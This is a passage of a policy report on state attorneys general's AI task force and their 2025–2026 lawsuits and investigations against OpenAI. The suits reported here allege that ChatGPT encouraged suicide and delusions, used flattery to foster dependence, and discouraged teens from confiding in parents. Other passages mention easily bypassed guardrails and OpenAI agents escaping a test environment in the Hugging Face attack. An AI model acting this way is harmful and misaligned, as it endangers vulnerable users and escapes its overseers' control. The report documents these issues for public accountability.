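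Brown did not sign the September letter. It had far fewer signers than the others, and most were Democrats. He may have disliked federal oversight of safety testing, or international cooperation to pace AI, but this is a guess. The clause against preemption was probably not his reason, since he had helped lead the November 2025 letter on that subject.

Jackson's absence from the two letters for the Kids Online Safety Act probably matters least, because in May he signed the letter against the KIDS Act, in which the AGs also supported the Senate bill.

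### Was the task force behind any of the letters?

The letters of May and August 2025 came before the task force. NAAG sent the November 2025 letter, which opposed a ban on state AI laws. For the December letter, companies were to send their answers to the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices. Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led all three letters on the children's bills, including the one in November 2026, as the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorney General Jones Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online* (2026) confirms. The September 2026 letter was probably not the task force's work, since Brown did not sign it.

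The task force could still have helped in private, for instance by making it easier for AGs who met through it to recruit one another as signers. But dozens of AGs were already agreeing on joint letters without it. No company has publicly agreed to the 16 demands the AGs made in their letter of December 2025. The task force may be better placed to get such an agreement, since OpenAI and Microsoft are already its partners.

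## How can states work with AI companies and sue them too?

The AI Task Force cannot stop an attorney general from suing one of its partners. By late November 2026, at least 12 states had sued OpenAI, all of them in the previous six months. Neither North Carolina nor Utah appears to be among them, although Utah's attorney general has told OpenAI that it may have broken the law.

### From Snapchat to ChatGPT

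In June 2025, before the task force existed, Utah sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, partly over My AI, the chatbot built into the app. Snap had launched My AI in 2023 with OpenAI's technology, but Utah sued only Snap. Less than five months after the suit, Brown announced OpenAI as a partner in the task force.

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state cited the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old. It alleged that the characters encouraged delusions and harmful behavior and that the company did little to intervene. It also alleged that the company called the service safe and suitable for minors without disclosing that a chatbot might assure a child it was real. Kentucky wants a permanent court order, civil penalties and the company's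 profits.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its main allegation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, is that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Uthmeier also sued Sam Altman personally.

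Florida relied on more than its consumer protection law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a dangerous product even if it was not careless. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, which could add up quickly if the court counts each misled user as a separate violation. It also asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that other plaintiffs would probably use the case as a model.

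Florida's Attorney General noted that prosecutors there had already opened a criminal investigation after reading chats between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before any trial. According to Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he argued that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, probably referring to the July attack on Hugging Face. The case, which began over what ChatGPT told its users, was now partly about how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

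### The multistate investigation

Eleven days after Florida sued, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of attorneys general. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reported that the coalition had 42 AGs and, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Letitia James of New York led it. Colorado is also one of the states leading the coalition, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The AGs asked for documents about advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, minors, sycophancy and safety policies.

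The December 2025 letter covered several of these subjects and also had 42 AGs as signers, though perhaps not the same 42. OpenAI could ignore the letter's demands with few immediate consequences, but the states can ask a court to enforce a subpoena. The timing added pressure because OpenAI had just filed preliminary paperwork to sell stock to the public.

OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the AGs' concerns seriously. The AGs said almost nothing. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported at the time that the Associated Press had asked a dozen of them for details and got no replies. No full list of the participating states appears to be public.

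### The eight lawsuits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compared the complaints and found that the states share lawyers and that long passages are identical. All the states' AGs are Republicans except Arizona's, who is a Democrat.

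Brenna Bird of Iowa said the states sued separately, rather than in one joint case, so that each AG could use their own state's laws, including its consumer fraud act. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska gave another reason: "I want to make sure that Nebraska parents are on a Nebraska jury." *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) covered the joint announcement where both spoke. Separate cases also make it harder for OpenAI to end the matter with a single win, since a ruling in Idaho does not decide the law in Kansas.

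The states' central allegation is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states argue that OpenAI created a false impression of safety by rating its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up, pointing to a nonprofit status that the states say it has largely abandoned, and pledging more computing power for safety research than it delivered. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out models with too little testing and that users could easily get around some of its guardrails.

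The states suing OpenAI mostly describe physical harm. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or assisted suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced users' delusions. Iowa cited lawsuits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and by parents whose teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that they say ChatGPT told him was safe. Arizona alleged that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

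The states also object to the chatbot's design, saying that its flattery and imitation of human feeling manipulate people into using it more and depending on it. They had already made this argument about social media. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children, and Montana sued partly under its privacy law.

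Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which act on a computer without a person directing each step. Idaho used the strongest language, warning of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." Such a threat will probably be much harder to prove than a claim that an age rating misled a parent.

The deception claims are more straightforward because a state may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, whereas a family suing over a child's suicide usually does. But the states would still have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading when it made them, and no court had yet decided that question. In April, the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) described claims of this kind as "novel and complex" and noted that none had been litigated to judgment. In mid-October, the eight new cases and Florida's were all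 still pending.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and better protect its users. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That would be an unusual order for a state court to issue under a consumer protection law. A judge would first need a way to decide whether a model was aligned, and researchers do not agree on one.

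OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI's best point may be that the states' examples may all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August 2026, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. This would not excuse any earlier deception, so it would do little to reduce the penalties, but it could matter more to a judge deciding what OpenAI must change now. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and they have some support from the watchdog group Common Sense Media. A week before the states sued, the group found that some of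 the teen protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

### Texas, California and Oregon

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

California followed on November 16 with a different kind of case. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focused on the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta rejected the idea of "rogue" AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable." He sued for unfair competition and public nuisance. A state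 can therefore use laws written for ordinary businesses to sue over a company's internal research, unless a judge rules otherwise.

Oregon sued the next day, also over harm to children. Attorney General Dan Rayfield announced an action in Multnomah County Circuit Court, alleging that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harming children and misled the public about its safety. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a chatbot that has given children instructions for suicide and written suicide notes. Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion, but a court could award far less or nothing.

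With these three, nine states with Republican AGs and three with Democratic ones had sued OpenAI. The issue is less partisan than it looked in October, when Arizona's AG was the only Democrat suing.

### Where North Carolina and Utah stand

Brown has come closer to suing OpenAI than Jackson has. On August 3, 2026, he and 14 other AGs wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) reads much more like the start of a legal case than the earlier joint letters. The AGs told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of documents for their offices' "review," and warned that if they sued, a court could punish it for failing to do so. They also wanted OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that such tests would be safe.

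Utah was reviewing OpenAI's conduct in August, nine months after Brown welcomed the company as a partner. Eight of the 15 states that signed the letter have sued OpenAI, Florida before the letter and the other seven after it, but Utah apparently has not. All 15 attorneys general who signed were Republicans, which probably explains why Jackson did not.

There is no public sign that North Carolina has sued OpenAI or is investigating it separately. Either chair could have joined the multistate investigation without announcing it. If the figure of 42 is right, three quarters of the country's 56 AGs are taking part, so it would be a little surprising if both Jackson and Brown had stayed out, though this is only a guess from the numbers.

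None of the actions described here is against Microsoft, the other partner. It is unclear whether the 12 states suing OpenAI have taken part in the task force. Dozens of AGs attended its first meeting, so some of the 12 were probably there, but no public list names them.

### Do the talks help or hinder enforcement?

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Microsoft received immunity, or even advance warning of lawsuits, in return for joining the task force. Jackson and Brown could not have promised immunity from other states, because each AG decides whether to sue. They could have agreed that their own offices would not sue, but Brown's August letter makes it hard to believe that he did.

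Attorneys general often talk to companies they may later sue, and they keep talking after they sue because that is how cases settle. Early conversations with a developer's engineers can help an AG understand the technology and write a better order after a lawsuit. A judge needs terms specific enough to enforce, and a request for "stronger protections" alone is too vague.

So far, though, AGs do not seem to have needed the task force for their lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix found that the October complaints drew on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint also cited lawsuits by parents. AGs can subpoena internal documents, as the multistate coalition did.

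There is also little evidence that the task force delayed other states. On April 29, 2026, 15 weeks after the task force's first meeting, Iowa asked for permission to hire outside lawyers to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. Twelve other AGs sued OpenAI within about a year, despite its partnership with two AGs.

It is harder to tell whether the partnership delayed lawsuits by the chairs themselves. Neither has sued, but that proves little, because if the 12 suing states had been picked at random from the 50, both North Carolina and Utah would have been left out about 57 percent of the time. Still, Jackson or Brown would risk more by suing than Uthmeier did, since a lawsuit could end the cooperation each has publicly championed. An AG can also put off a case without telling anyone, so the public would not see a delay.

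Critics could more reasonably worry that working with AGs from both parties makes a company look responsible. Partnership is no defense to deception, but a company could use it to persuade parents or legislators that its product is safe. When OpenAI answered the October lawsuits, it stressed its willingness to work with states, though it did not mention the task force. The chairs could make it harder to present partnership as a sign of safety by stating publicly that partners get no special treatment and that the enforcement lawyers in their offices decide cases independently, but neither seems to have done so.

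The lawsuits may damage the talks more than the reverse. An OpenAI employee who tells the task force that age prediction often fails could be giving evidence to a dozen states with open cases, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to approve anything its staff told the group. Nobody has announced a confidentiality agreement, and without one the companies have a growing reason to say little beyond what they have already made public.

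### Binding terms and permanent staff

A lawsuit can win commitments that states can enforce in court, which a voluntary group cannot. The clearest example is the August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. It ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, put the amount at $18 billion, while the Illinois attorney general put it at $17 billion.

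But the settlement took almost three years. Forty-two AGs sued Meta in 2023, and a child who was 13 then was about 16 by August 2026. A chatbot company may replace its main model several times in that time, so terms written for one version could be out of date before a judge approved them. A task force could in principle agree on a safeguard in months and revise it as the technology changed.

The settlement does not bind Meta's competitors, but Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has made much the same appeal by calling for rules that cover the whole industry. The appeal is partly self-interested, since neither company wants to bear costs that its rivals avoid, but it is also a fair argument for what Jackson and Brown are attempting. If OpenAI eventually settles with the states, other developers could adopt the same terms through the task force without waiting to be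 sued.

New York instead set up a permanent AI enforcement unit in November 2026. Most AGs have to move lawyers from other work or hire outside lawyers for a large case. Iowa told its Executive Council that suing OpenAI would take "extensive resources" and recommended paying the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent-fee basis, under which a firm's pay depends on winning money. It is unclear whether the eight states share this firm.

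Contingent fees let a small state sue a very large company without paying the lawyers up front. They also give the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to a product change that earns them nothing, although the AG can still insist on the change. Permanent staff don't have that incentive, and they can keep checking the company after the case ends. Continued checking matters with chatbots because a company can change how its model behaves overnight.

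Few states could afford a unit like New York's. The task force could help them share test results and train investigators together, without OpenAI or Microsoft taking part.
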